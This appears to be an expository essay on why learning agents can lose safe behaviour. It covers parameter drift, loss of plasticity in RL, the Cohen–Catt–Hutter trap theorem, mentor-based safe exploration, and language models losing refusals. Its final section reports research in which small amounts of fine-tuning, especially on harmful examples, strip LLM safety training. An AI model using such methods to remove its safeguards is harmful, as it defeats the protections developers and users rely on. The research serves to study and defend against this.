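When a controller estimates several unknowns, steady operation may not give it enough information to tell them apart. Suppose it predicts an output as *a* times the input plus *b*, and the input is always 1. The values *a* = 2, *b* = 3 and *a* = 50, *b* = −45 both predict 5, so small errors can push the estimates from one pair towards the other without making its predictions less accurate. If the input then changes to 2, the first pair predicts 7 and the second predicts 55. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* analyses the sudden failures, called bursts, that can follow when inputs vary too little, even if the disturbances are tiny.

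Engineers can prevent this by deliberately varying the input, which they call persistent excitation. It serves the same purpose as the probing component in dual control and has the same drawback, which is that a controller has to disturb its own operation even when it is working well. It wouldn't help in the worked example, where varying the input would only make the gain rise faster.

### An ant that stops walking

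Deep reinforcement learners can also fail when ordinary training continues. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk forwards using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. The floor, the robot and the reward stayed the same for 50 million steps. Averaged over 30 runs, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode.

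PPO limits how much it changes the policy in each round of updates, but not how much the policy changes over many rounds. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, such as 20%, in one round. Each round starts from the latest policy, so ten rises of 20% would make an action about six times as likely.

Inside the networks, most units had stopped responding and the weights had grown steadily. Dohare and colleagues call the underlying problem loss of plasticity: a network gradually becomes less able to learn. They showed it most clearly by training networks on thousands of image classification tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses, all about equally difficult. By the 2,000th task, networks that had got up to 88% right on early tasks did little better than a simple linear model, and sometimes worse.

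L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, reduced the ant's decline. Like the leak in adaptive control, it pulls every weight towards zero. But the weights became so small that the ant couldn't commit to good behaviour. Dohare and colleagues got better results by adding continual backpropagation, which repeatedly resets a tiny proportion of the least-used units to random values.

*Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports the collapse on several simulated robots but not on others. Where it happened, updates changed the policy by larger and larger amounts. Keeping every weight within fixed limits, which is much the same as projection, prevented the collapse and let performance keep improving. *No Representation, No Trust* (2024) links the growing changes to deterioration in the network's internal representation of the agent's situation, which makes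 PPO's own limit on policy changes ineffective.

### Disputed causes and partial cures

Recent papers disagree about the cause. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, point to the random noise that PPO adds to each action to explore. The noise's standard deviation, *σ*, tends to shrink during training. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, as *σ* shrinks, the size of the updates grows at least as fast as 1/*σ*, and the sharpness of the objective (how strongly it curves) grows like 1/*σ*².

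Gradient descent is generally stable only if its step size is below 2 divided by the sharpness. When *σ* falls from 1 to 0.1, the sharpness rises about a hundredfold, so the largest stable step shrinks by the same factor. On this account, a fixed step size that was safe early in training can become unsafe because the agent has grown more precise, much as the rising gain became unsafe when it passed 20.

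They tested this on the ant with friction that changed every 2 million steps. Shrinking the step size in line with *σ*² prevented the collapse, but the reward levelled off just above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000. They then gave ordinary PPO the same noise levels over time as an agent trained with L2 regularization, and it did equally well. So L2 regularization seems to have helped mainly by keeping the noise up. When they switched the noise off for a final test, the policies trained with continual backpropagation earned 20% less than the other two, which contradicts the ranking Dohare and colleagues reported.

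Restoring the noise also helped a robot arm adapt after one joint locked. On the real arm, the average score rose from about −0.01 to 0.045, although Grieco and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method.

McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, focus on the network's units instead. They found that resetting units completely can itself cause collapse, because it changes the network abruptly. Their method moves each unit only part of the way back towards a fresh starting value, and moves little-used units furthest. They trained simulated ants for 400 million steps and defined a collapse as a fall of at least 8,000 in reward that lasted 4 million steps. Their method had no collapses in 15 runs, while every other method they compared had some. Ordinary training ended with an average reward below zero. However, a true collapse rate as high as 18%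 is compatible with seeing none in 15 runs.

Two of the complete-reset methods also had no collapses if only falls of 10,000 or more are counted. If falls of 4,000 are counted too, ordinary training and every complete-reset method collapsed in more than 40% of runs, while the paper's method still never did.

Neither explanation covers every case. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of agents trained with a different algorithm. In the hardest settings, the agents failed mainly because their estimates of future reward were unstable. They also found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, so it may not explain every late collapse.

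*SingularClip* (2026) describes research on another cause: the objective loses its curvature in most directions when the task changes. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) cites evidence that PPO can stall when its samples are too small to represent the true objective, and that larger batches of independent experience often help. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted more than 50 proposed fixes. They found that general regularization methods often beat specialized ones, and urged researchers to work out the mechanisms first.

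### Forgetting a danger and losing the ability to learn

Forgetting a danger and losing plasticity are different failures, and they need different remedies. An agent that forgets a danger may still learn well, like the DQN in Cart-Pole, which kept relearning and failing again. An agent that has lost plasticity may remember everything it learned but be unable to learn more. Fresh units help a network learn something new, but they hold no information about past dangers. Storing examples of those dangers helps the agent remember them but doesn't restore its ability to learn.

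Forgetting directly supports the island argument, because the agent had an acceptable policy and learning from its own accurate experience led it to a dangerous one. The objection that feedback will correct a learner is right in a sense, since each fall teaches the DQN to be careful again, but each correction comes only after a catastrophe. Parameter drift also supports the argument, and in that case the feedback makes the problem worse.

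Loss of plasticity alone doesn't show that learning can make an agent unsafe. An agent that can't learn keeps behaving as it did, like the reactive planners. On the picture tasks, the failure was an inability to learn new things. That becomes dangerous if the surroundings change and old behaviour stops being safe, or if the agent has already left the safe region and can't learn its way back. In the ant's case, updates to its policy destroyed a way of walking that worked, which is what Bryson and Hauser feared, and loss of plasticity may explain why it never recovered. But the ant's task had no separate measure of danger, so its collapse shows that learning can ruin competence and only suggests that it can ruin safety.

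Researchers have begun to test safety itself. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, used a simulated running robot that must stay below 3.2 metres per second while it loses and regains a leg every million steps. Across this and two other tests, existing methods generally could not respect the safety limits and remember earlier conditions at the same time. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that an algorithm designed for safety forgot more than one designed to remember, which penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Combining the two reduced the forgetting. (Language models can also lose safe behaviour in further training.)

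*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies projection to this problem. It computes a region of weights around a safe policy within which the network provably keeps its safe behaviour on the original task. If an update takes the weights outside this region, the method moves them back inside. Agents trained without restrictions could forget the safe behaviour, and so could agents trained with the penalty on changing important weights. The proof has to cover every safety-critical state, so the method works only when there are finitely many states and actions. In larger environments, the restriction also seemed to leave the agent less able to learn the new task.

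An engineer can avoid all of these failures by saving the best policy and switching learning off. If Dohare and colleagues had stopped training at 3 million steps, their ant would presumably have kept walking as long as the floor stayed the same, but it would have needed to keep learning if the floor's friction changed.

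## An agent that must try everything

An agent that never switches learning off has to keep exploring, since otherwise it can't find out whether something better is available. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that if an agent is guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment, then under one assumption about the true environment it ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The safe region here is every state except traps, which the agent can't recover from.

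### The guarantee and the assumption

At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy at a given moment is the average reward it is expected to earn from then on, with later rewards counting for less. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero with probability 1. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the gap to shrink to zero on average over time, so the agent may still have lapses.

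The best possible value is measured from the agent's current situation, so a rover stuck in a crater meets the standard if it does as well as any rover could from the bottom of that crater. This standard is weaker than the more common one of low regret, where regret is the reward an agent has missed compared with the best policy from the start. Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in trap-free worlds fall into traps in worlds that have them. Cohen and colleagues showed that agents that meet even the weaker standard are doomed.

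The No Heaven assumption is that nothing the agent can do in the true environment brings its value arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can receive the maximum reward repeatedly, but it can't guarantee near-maximal reward forever.

### Why the agent must try everything

Suppose a rover keeps coming to the start of a crumbling ledge. It has crossed the ledge ten times and will never cross it again. The proof shows that such a rover can't be strongly asymptotically optimal:

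1. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one, except that the eleventh crossing brings maximum reward forever. This world is computable, so the guarantee has to hold there too.
2. The rover never makes an eleventh crossing, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way.
3. In the second world, the best possible value at the start of the ledge is 1. By the No Heaven assumption, the rover's own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount.
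4. The rover comes to the ledge again and again, so the gap never closes. The rover fails the standard in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee.

The same argument works for any number of crossings and any behaviour a program could carry out. The agent must therefore try every such behaviour infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If one of these behaviours destroys the agent with probability at least *ε* each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which goes to zero as *n* grows. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if the opportunities end, so that no recurring situation offers even a small fixed chance of destruction. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities "incapacitated". Chess programs normally can't destroy themselves, but an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much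 of its power to act before self-destruction became impossible.

The theorem covers any event, which either happens or becomes inaccessible, so it applies equally to an agent destroying something else. The result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents is slightly weaker and covers only opportunities that keep arising in a fixed share of steps.

### Three hundred trials

If each independent trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, an agent has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of surviving 300 trials and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving 1,000.

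This calculation assumes that the agent keeps trying and that the risk stays at 1%. An agent that stopped trying or became more skilful could survive. If the risk on trial *k* were 1/(*k* + 1)², starting at 25% and falling to 11% and then 6%, the agent would have an even chance of surviving forever. Under the theorem, however, an asymptotically optimal agent can't stop, and becoming more skilful doesn't help because it also has to keep trying the clumsy ways of crossing the ledge. The trials don't need to be independent either, as long as each one carries at least the minimum risk *ε* whatever happened before.

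But the theorem doesn't establish how soon disaster will happen. An agent that crossed the ledge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would make 40 crossings in its first trillion steps. With a 1% risk each time, it would have a 67% chance of surviving them all. An agent with a limited working life might well reach the end of it undamaged.

### Is the standard at fault?

A cautious agent has little reason to want this kind of optimality. The guarantee has to hold even in the world where the eleventh crossing leads to heaven, which may have a one in a trillion chance of being real. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never rule it out.

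*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that the standard also counts an agent as a success once it has entered a permanent hell, because all its actions are then equally good.

An agent that weighs possible worlds by their probability can decide that it has explored enough. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown moment and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that this moment will never come. The agent values reward at each step 90% as much as reward at the step before. Trying the second action once at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries that action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the moment will never come. Another try would then lower its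 expected value to at most 0.455, so it stops trying the second action.

AIXI, an idealised agent that considers all computable worlds and maximises expected reward, may stop exploring in this way. It isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its behaviour reasonable. So the theorem seems to me more a case against one definition of success than against learning. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that people who study safe exploration need to decide what they are trying to achieve.

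Giving up the standard doesn't by itself make an agent safe. An agent that goes by probabilities is only as cautious as its initial beliefs. If it starts out confident that the ledge is solid, it will cross. It may also stop exploring too soon and settle for 0.5 when 1 was available, like the agent that stayed at behaviour 3.

### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming ergodicity, which means the agent can get from any state to any other with a suitable policy. An ergodic world has no traps, so trying everything does no lasting harm. Resetting the agent to its starting point after each run has much the same effect.

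The ergodicity assumption implies that an agent can recover from any mistake, so it excludes the irreversible mistakes that a designer needs to worry about. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most physical systems would break before they had explored to any reasonable extent. Cohen and colleagues observe that an algorithm that assumes one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another kind, but one that assumes every mistake is recoverable may fail catastrophically when that is false.

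Without the assumption that mistakes can be undone, an agent can't be sure of learning to act well. Kosoy (2019) shows this in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* with two possible worlds. In one, action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step, while action *b* leads to a state that gives 0 forever. In the other, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell beforehand which world it is in, and it can't undo a wrong choice. If it tosses a coin, its regret, meaning the reward it misses, averages half the possible total, however long it runs. Kosoy defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow at least in proportion to time.

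The agent therefore needs some knowledge that it didn't get by trial and error. A designer can supply it in advance, as probabilities or rules, or a person can supply it while the agent learns.

### Exploring only where there is a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent probabilities for what the world might be like and restrict it to safe policies. A policy is safe at level *δ* if an agent recalled at a random moment can return to its starting state with probability at least *δ*. Skiers follow a similar rule when they avoid a slope that ends in a valley without a lift.

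The safe region in this method is a set of policies rather than a list of permitted states or actions, because the safety of an action can depend on how often the agent repeats it. At a safety level of 0.8, an action with a 20% chance of breaking the agent may be acceptable once, but not if the agent repeats it forever. The method also requires a single plan for getting back that works with probability *δ* across all the worlds the agent considers possible. It isn't enough that each world contains some way back. If the route home is equally likely to lie to the left or the right, and a wrong turn is fatal, the agent has only an even chance of returning.

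Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter test that a computer can run quickly, but it rejects some safe policies. In one small example, the way back was blocked in one of five equally likely cases, a 20% risk, but the test counted it as 40%.

In one simulation, a rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it couldn't leave. Its learning was measured by how much its uncertainty about the terrain fell.

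| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| No safety rule | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a safety rule soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious of the others learned more than twice as much. A safety bound can therefore help an agent explore, although among the bounded rovers, those that took more risk learned more. No policy met a safety level of 1. Even at a level of exactly 0.98, the chance of losing at least one rover over 35 missions is about 51%.

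In earlier work, Moldovan and Abbeel required every move to be eventually reversible according to the map the agent had so far. Moves that had looked unsafe became available as the map filled in. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines a similar requirement with a certified region that grows as SafeOpt's does. Without such a requirement, a rover that always avoids steep slopes may still end up somewhere with no safe move left.

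An agent can cause harm even if it always has a way back. A household robot can return to its charger after breaking a vase, and the method will count the trip as safe unless the state description includes the vase. The rule also excludes useful actions that can't be undone, such as a surgeon's first cut.

### Letting a mentor explore

People rely on parents to deal with the same problem. Cohen and colleagues point out that parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. By the time the parents step back, the child should know enough to judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate.

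An agent called Mentee never explores by itself. It assigns probabilities to all computable environments and to the policies its mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much it would learn by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes the action it expects to be best.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of handing control to the mentor falls to zero. It needs less and less help because there is only a limited amount to learn. If its initial uncertainty is 100 bits, the mentor can teach it at most 100 bits on average, so it can't keep expecting to learn another bit forever.

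Mentee was tested on a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee handed control to its mentor in about 7% of steps and got more reward on average than the mentor did. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

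It is generous to assume that a mentor knows every trap. Cohen and colleagues also admit that they can't guarantee Mentee's safety overall, because it may walk into a trap while doing what it wrongly believes is best. They think it is better to have a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions, if that person can recognise danger as it arises. But a mentor may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar, and may not be able to recognise the danger.

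### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy's agent achieves more, but under stronger assumptions. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the world and how an advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap, so any action it might take is safe. It must also take the best long-term action with at least some small probability.

The agent drops hypotheses that have become very improbable. It regularly picks one of the remaining hypotheses at random, according to their current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise it lets the advisor act and learns from what happens.

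Kosoy proved that regret grows at most as the ¾ power of the planning horizon, while the number of delegations grows roughly as the ¼ power. If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on regret becomes 8 times larger and the number of delegations roughly doubles. The agent approaches optimal reward even if the advisor is mediocre most of the time.

The limits also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so 10,000 hypotheses multiply them by about a million. The guarantee doesn't apply if the true world isn't among the hypotheses.

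### Asking only in unfamiliar situations

An agent in the real world rarely meets the same situation twice, so it has to judge which situations are similar. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied this problem in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In their model, the agent's overall score is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. A low average risk isn't enough, because a 99.9% chance in every round leaves only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. They require the agent's total extra risk, compared with its mentor's, to fall to zero as the number of rounds grows.

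Local generalization is the assumption that the agent can transfer advice between similar situations. If it uses the mentor's action from situation *x*′ in situation *x*, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations. SafeOpt relies on a very similar assumption about scores.

Asking for help isn't enough by itself to keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice about one.

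Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, *L* is 1, and the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections remain unexplained, and in these the agent guesses wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. After about 450,000 wrong guesses, the agent's chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 80,000, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

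Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn in a setting without catastrophes. They combine a standard learning algorithm, which limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's choices, with a rule for when to ask the mentor. The agent asks whenever its situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action it now proposes. This keeps the extra risk from each mistake small. Both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks then fall to zero.

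The 2025 paper extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in worlds with traps. It compares the agent with a mentor who started in the same place, so an agent in hell no longer counts as a success. The algorithm is the same. Because the agent never sees how risky its actions are, it has to be safe under any definition of catastrophe, including one that counts drifting into worse states than the mentor would reach. This safety also keeps its reward close to the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for worlds with traps and infinitely many states.

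The guarantee becomes very weak when situations have many features. With *n* features, the limit on the share of steps in which the agent asks shrinks as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps. Halving that limit takes 16 times as many steps with one feature and about 4 million times as many with ten. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has.

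### Mentors who err or answer too late

These guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely, and an agent that matches it does no better. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is available who is almost always safe.

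Kosoy's agent is especially vulnerable to its advisor's mistakes. If the advisor takes an unsafe action even once, the agent rules out every hypothesis in which that action is unsafe, including the true one. It may then repeat the action without asking.

These models also all assume that help arrives before the agent has to act. Moldovan and Abbeel put the signal delay to a Mars rover at 16.6 minutes, during which the rover could travel about 20 metres. The rover can stop and wait, but a car moving at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in the two seconds a driver takes to respond.

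### Declining to act

An agent with no mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that already has a policy that works well in familiar situations. In each round, the agent either follows that policy (commits) or does nothing (abstains). If it abstains, it gets a reward of 0 and doesn't learn what reward it would have got by committing. If it commits, its reward is at most 1, but its loss can be arbitrarily large.

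Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action at least once, including committing. Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a central, fully familiar one where committing is beneficial. The reward for committing changes by at most *L* per unit of distance. They proved that if very unfamiliar situations are common enough to make the average distance infinite, committing once just to try it can lead to an infinite expected loss.

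Caution can't always succeed either. Suppose *L* is 1 and the agent faces 1,000 rounds, all at distance 1,000. Committing might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999. Trying once could lose the agent 999, and never trying could make it miss out on 1,000, so either way it risks about as much as it could earn in its whole life. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can guarantee low regret in such cases.

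The algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds. It always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the results show that doing so is harmful. It is therefore optimistic where a mistake would be tolerable and pessimistic everywhere else.

For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round falls to zero, though sometimes slowly. In one simulation, situations follow a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common. With 500,000 rounds, the trusted radius is about 13, and about 5% of situations lie beyond it. If committing would have given a reward of 1 everywhere, the agent gives up about 24,000 units of reward.

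The simulations also show when caution is worthwhile despite this drawback. A standard algorithm did well when committing was always good or when extreme situations were rare. It did terribly only when extreme situations were common and committing in them was harmful. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations.

The trusted radius grows with the number of rounds, so an agent with a longer future takes bigger risks. This makes sense only if the agent can recover its losses. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that every error in their model can be repaired over a long enough horizon, and they suggest studying inescapable traps next.

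They also assume that doing nothing is always safe. A program can safely decline to answer a question, but a surgical robot that stops halfway through an operation may do as much harm as one that carries on.

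## Language models that lose safe behaviour in further training

Much of a language model's safety training also teaches it to decline to act. Developers first train the model to predict text from an enormous collection, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but does not teach it to refuse requests. They then show it examples of good answers and reward the answers that people prefer, until it follows ordinary instructions and refuses harmful ones. Researchers call the result an aligned model.

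Many organisations then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own examples, such as a hospital's past letters to patients. Each training step shifts the weights to make the example answers more probable. Nothing in this objective protects the model's refusals of harmful requests. The safe region here is the set of weights with which the model still refuses such requests.

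### Harmless examples that weakened refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how ordinary fine-tuning affects refusals. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They sent each model 330 harmful requests before and after training, 30 in each of 11 categories that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5.

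| Model | Training examples | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Both models are now long out of date, so the figures don't describe current models, but the finding prompted much of the later research. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Training on ten openly harmful examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%, although its makers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make it safe.

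Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why further training on harmless data can make a model less safe. The model may forget its safety training, much as reinforcement learners forget dangers they no longer encounter. Or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that a model trained only on examples of compliance becomes more compliant in general.

Adding examples of refusals to the training data only partly restored GPT-3.5 Turbo's safe behaviour, which suggests that forgetting was not the whole problem. With 250 such examples added to Alpaca, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still four times the original rate. The researchers did not find this surprising, because the original safety training had used people's preferences as well as examples to copy.

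### A flat basin with a steep edge

How far can a model's weights move before it stops refusing? Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, investigated this by changing the weights at random. They drew a random number for every weight, which together give a direction *d* in the space of all weights. They then rescaled *d* layer by layer, so that its size in each layer matched the size of that layer's own weights, and tested models with the weights

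*θ* + *αd*

where *θ* stands for the original weights and *α* runs from −0.5 to 0.5. At *α* = 0.1, every layer has changed by a tenth of its own size, and at *α* = −0.1 it has changed by the same amount in the opposite direction.

They did this with instruction-following versions of four popular models that anyone can download (LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna), each with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each altered model received 80 harmful requests. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that contained no standard refusal phrase.

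In all four models, altered versions with weights near the original refused as reliably as the original, but beyond a certain distance refusals disappeared abruptly. Peng and colleagues named the region where refusals stay reliable the safety basin, because on a graph of attack success it forms the flat bottom of a hollow.

Ability, measured by scores on questions about mathematics, history and policy, is highest around the original weights and, unlike safety, declines gradually with distance. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests while it is still competent. At *α* = −0.25, LLaMA2 could still work out a company's spending over two years, but it also began to help with a harmful request. It refused that request at *α* = 0.25, so the safe region can extend further in one direction than in the other. At *α* = −0.5 and *α* = 0.5, it produced gibberish.

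To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. If *S* is the attack success rate at a tested point,

VISAGE = average of (100 − *S*) over the tested points where *S* is below 100

Suppose *S* is 0 at ten points, 40 at two and 100 at eight. The score is (10 × 100 + 2 × 60)/12, or about 93. Taken literally, the formula leaves out the eight points where safety failed completely, so the score measures the basin's depth and reflects little of its width. Peng and colleagues also describe the score as an average depth and list a measure of width as future work.

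They expected models with higher scores to withstand fine-tuning better. LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. After training on ten harmful examples, LLaMA2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna with 89.2%. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4% and 96.7%. The order matches the prediction, but only two models were compared, and neither was a safe assistant afterwards.

Peng and colleagues also saved LLaMA2's weights after each of five passes over the harmful examples and plotted them on the map of the basin. Each pass took the model further from its starting point, and it ended up outside the basin. When they trained the model on 100 harmful examples together with 100 refusals, it stayed inside and still refused almost every request. Qi and colleagues had tried the same proportions with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which still gave harmful answers to 23% of requests, so how well this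 remedy works seems to depend on the model and the test.

An aligned model isn't always safer than models with slightly different weights. When Peng and colleagues removed Vicuna's default system prompt, some small random changes to its weights made it safer, probably because its developers had rarely trained it without that prompt.

### Most directions are flat and one is a cliff

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed that the direction in which a model's weights move matters more than the distance, so fine-tuning isn't necessarily safe just because it moves them only a little. They tested safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding on several models, and found basins for all four when they moved the weights in random directions. When they had a program search for the most damaging direction, all four abilities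 collapsed at the smallest step on their graphs.

Testing a sample of random directions is enough to estimate what share of them is flat. On Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established with 99% confidence that the safety score stays exactly the same in more than 90% of directions at a stated scale of *σ* = 0.01, where *σ* is the typical size of the random change to each weight. With their sample of 100,000, about 90,250 flat results are enough to support that claim. At *σ* = 0.02, the share they could establish fell to 65%. They give scales of 0.003 and 0.03 for closely related tests, so the width of the basin is uncertain, though there is little doubt that it exists.

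Such tests can miss a cliff because the weights can move in so many directions. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and each changes at random by about 0.003. The total distance moved is 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or about 251. This is spread over 7 billion independent directions, so the weights typically move only about 0.003 along any one of them. If there is a cliff 0.01 away in one direction, the random step will almost certainly not go over it, even though the step is 25,000 times as long as that distance. Training can go over the cliff because it moves the weights in a chosen direction.

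The distances that Chen and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B show how much this matters:

| Change to the weights | Distance |
|---|---|
| Random change with *σ* = 0.003 | 251 |
| Fine-tuning by its makers to handle longer texts | 152 |
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca, at two learning rates | 0.25 and 3.14 |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 0.071 |

They also tested how safety changes as the weights move further in each of these directions. In the direction of the makers' own fine-tuning, the basin was about as wide as in random directions. In the Alpaca direction, it was narrower and had steeper sides. In the harmful direction, safety collapsed quickly, while general knowledge, mathematics and coding ability remained. The effect of fine-tuning on safety therefore lies somewhere between that of a random step and that of the worst step, depending on the data.

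This changes the explanation that Peng and colleagues gave. Harmful fine-tuning does take a model out of the safe region, but it does so by moving the model a very short way in a direction where the edge is closer than random changes reveal. Alpaca examples moved Qwen's weights by at most 3.14, yet examples of the same kind weakened refusals in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. Chen and colleagues therefore seem too hopeful when they take the short distances in the table as a sign that common fine-tuning stays within the basin and so preserves earlier abilities.

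### A guarantee that covers very short moves

Chen and colleagues also proved a bound that holds in every direction, including the worst. It concerns an average. Take many copies of a model, change each at random at scale *σ*, and let *A*(*θ*) be their average safety score, from 0 to 1. If fine-tuning moves the weights from *θ* to *θ*′, then

*A*(*θ*′) ≥ *A*(*θ*) − (distance from *θ* to *θ*′) / (√(2π) · *σ*)

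A small change to the original model may sharply lower its score, but the average score over random changes to the model can fall only gradually. In a wider basin, the average stays high even when *σ*, the size of the random changes, is larger. Doubling *σ* halves the greatest possible drop in the average score for a given change to the model.

With *σ* = 0.003, moving the weights by 0.001 can lower the average score by at most 0.13. At a distance of 0.0075, the possible loss is 1, which is the whole score, so the bound guarantees nothing. The harmful fine-tuning in the table moved the weights more than nine times that far, and the longer Alpaca run moved them over 400 times that far. Even a tighter version of the bound guarantees nothing beyond about 0.01. For the guarantee to apply, a developer would also have to run randomly altered copies of the model instead of the model itself.

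The bound still gives a reason to look for wider basins. Larger models tend to have them, with Qwen2.5-32B's basin nearly twice as wide as the 7B version's, while the 0.5B version hardly has one. Chen and colleagues also widened the basin of a small model with 127 million weights by adding random noise to the weights throughout its first training. Later fine-tuning raised its prediction error on the original kind of text by 0.40, compared with 0.55 for a model trained without noise. However, they measured forgetting of text rather than loss of safety.

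### Is good behaviour still a small island?

Bryson and Hauser's argument depends on good behaviour being rare, which seemed likely because most changes to a complicated agent should break something. The random tests are evidence against that reason. After small random changes to all 7 billion of its weights, a language model usually still refuses the same requests and solves the same problems.

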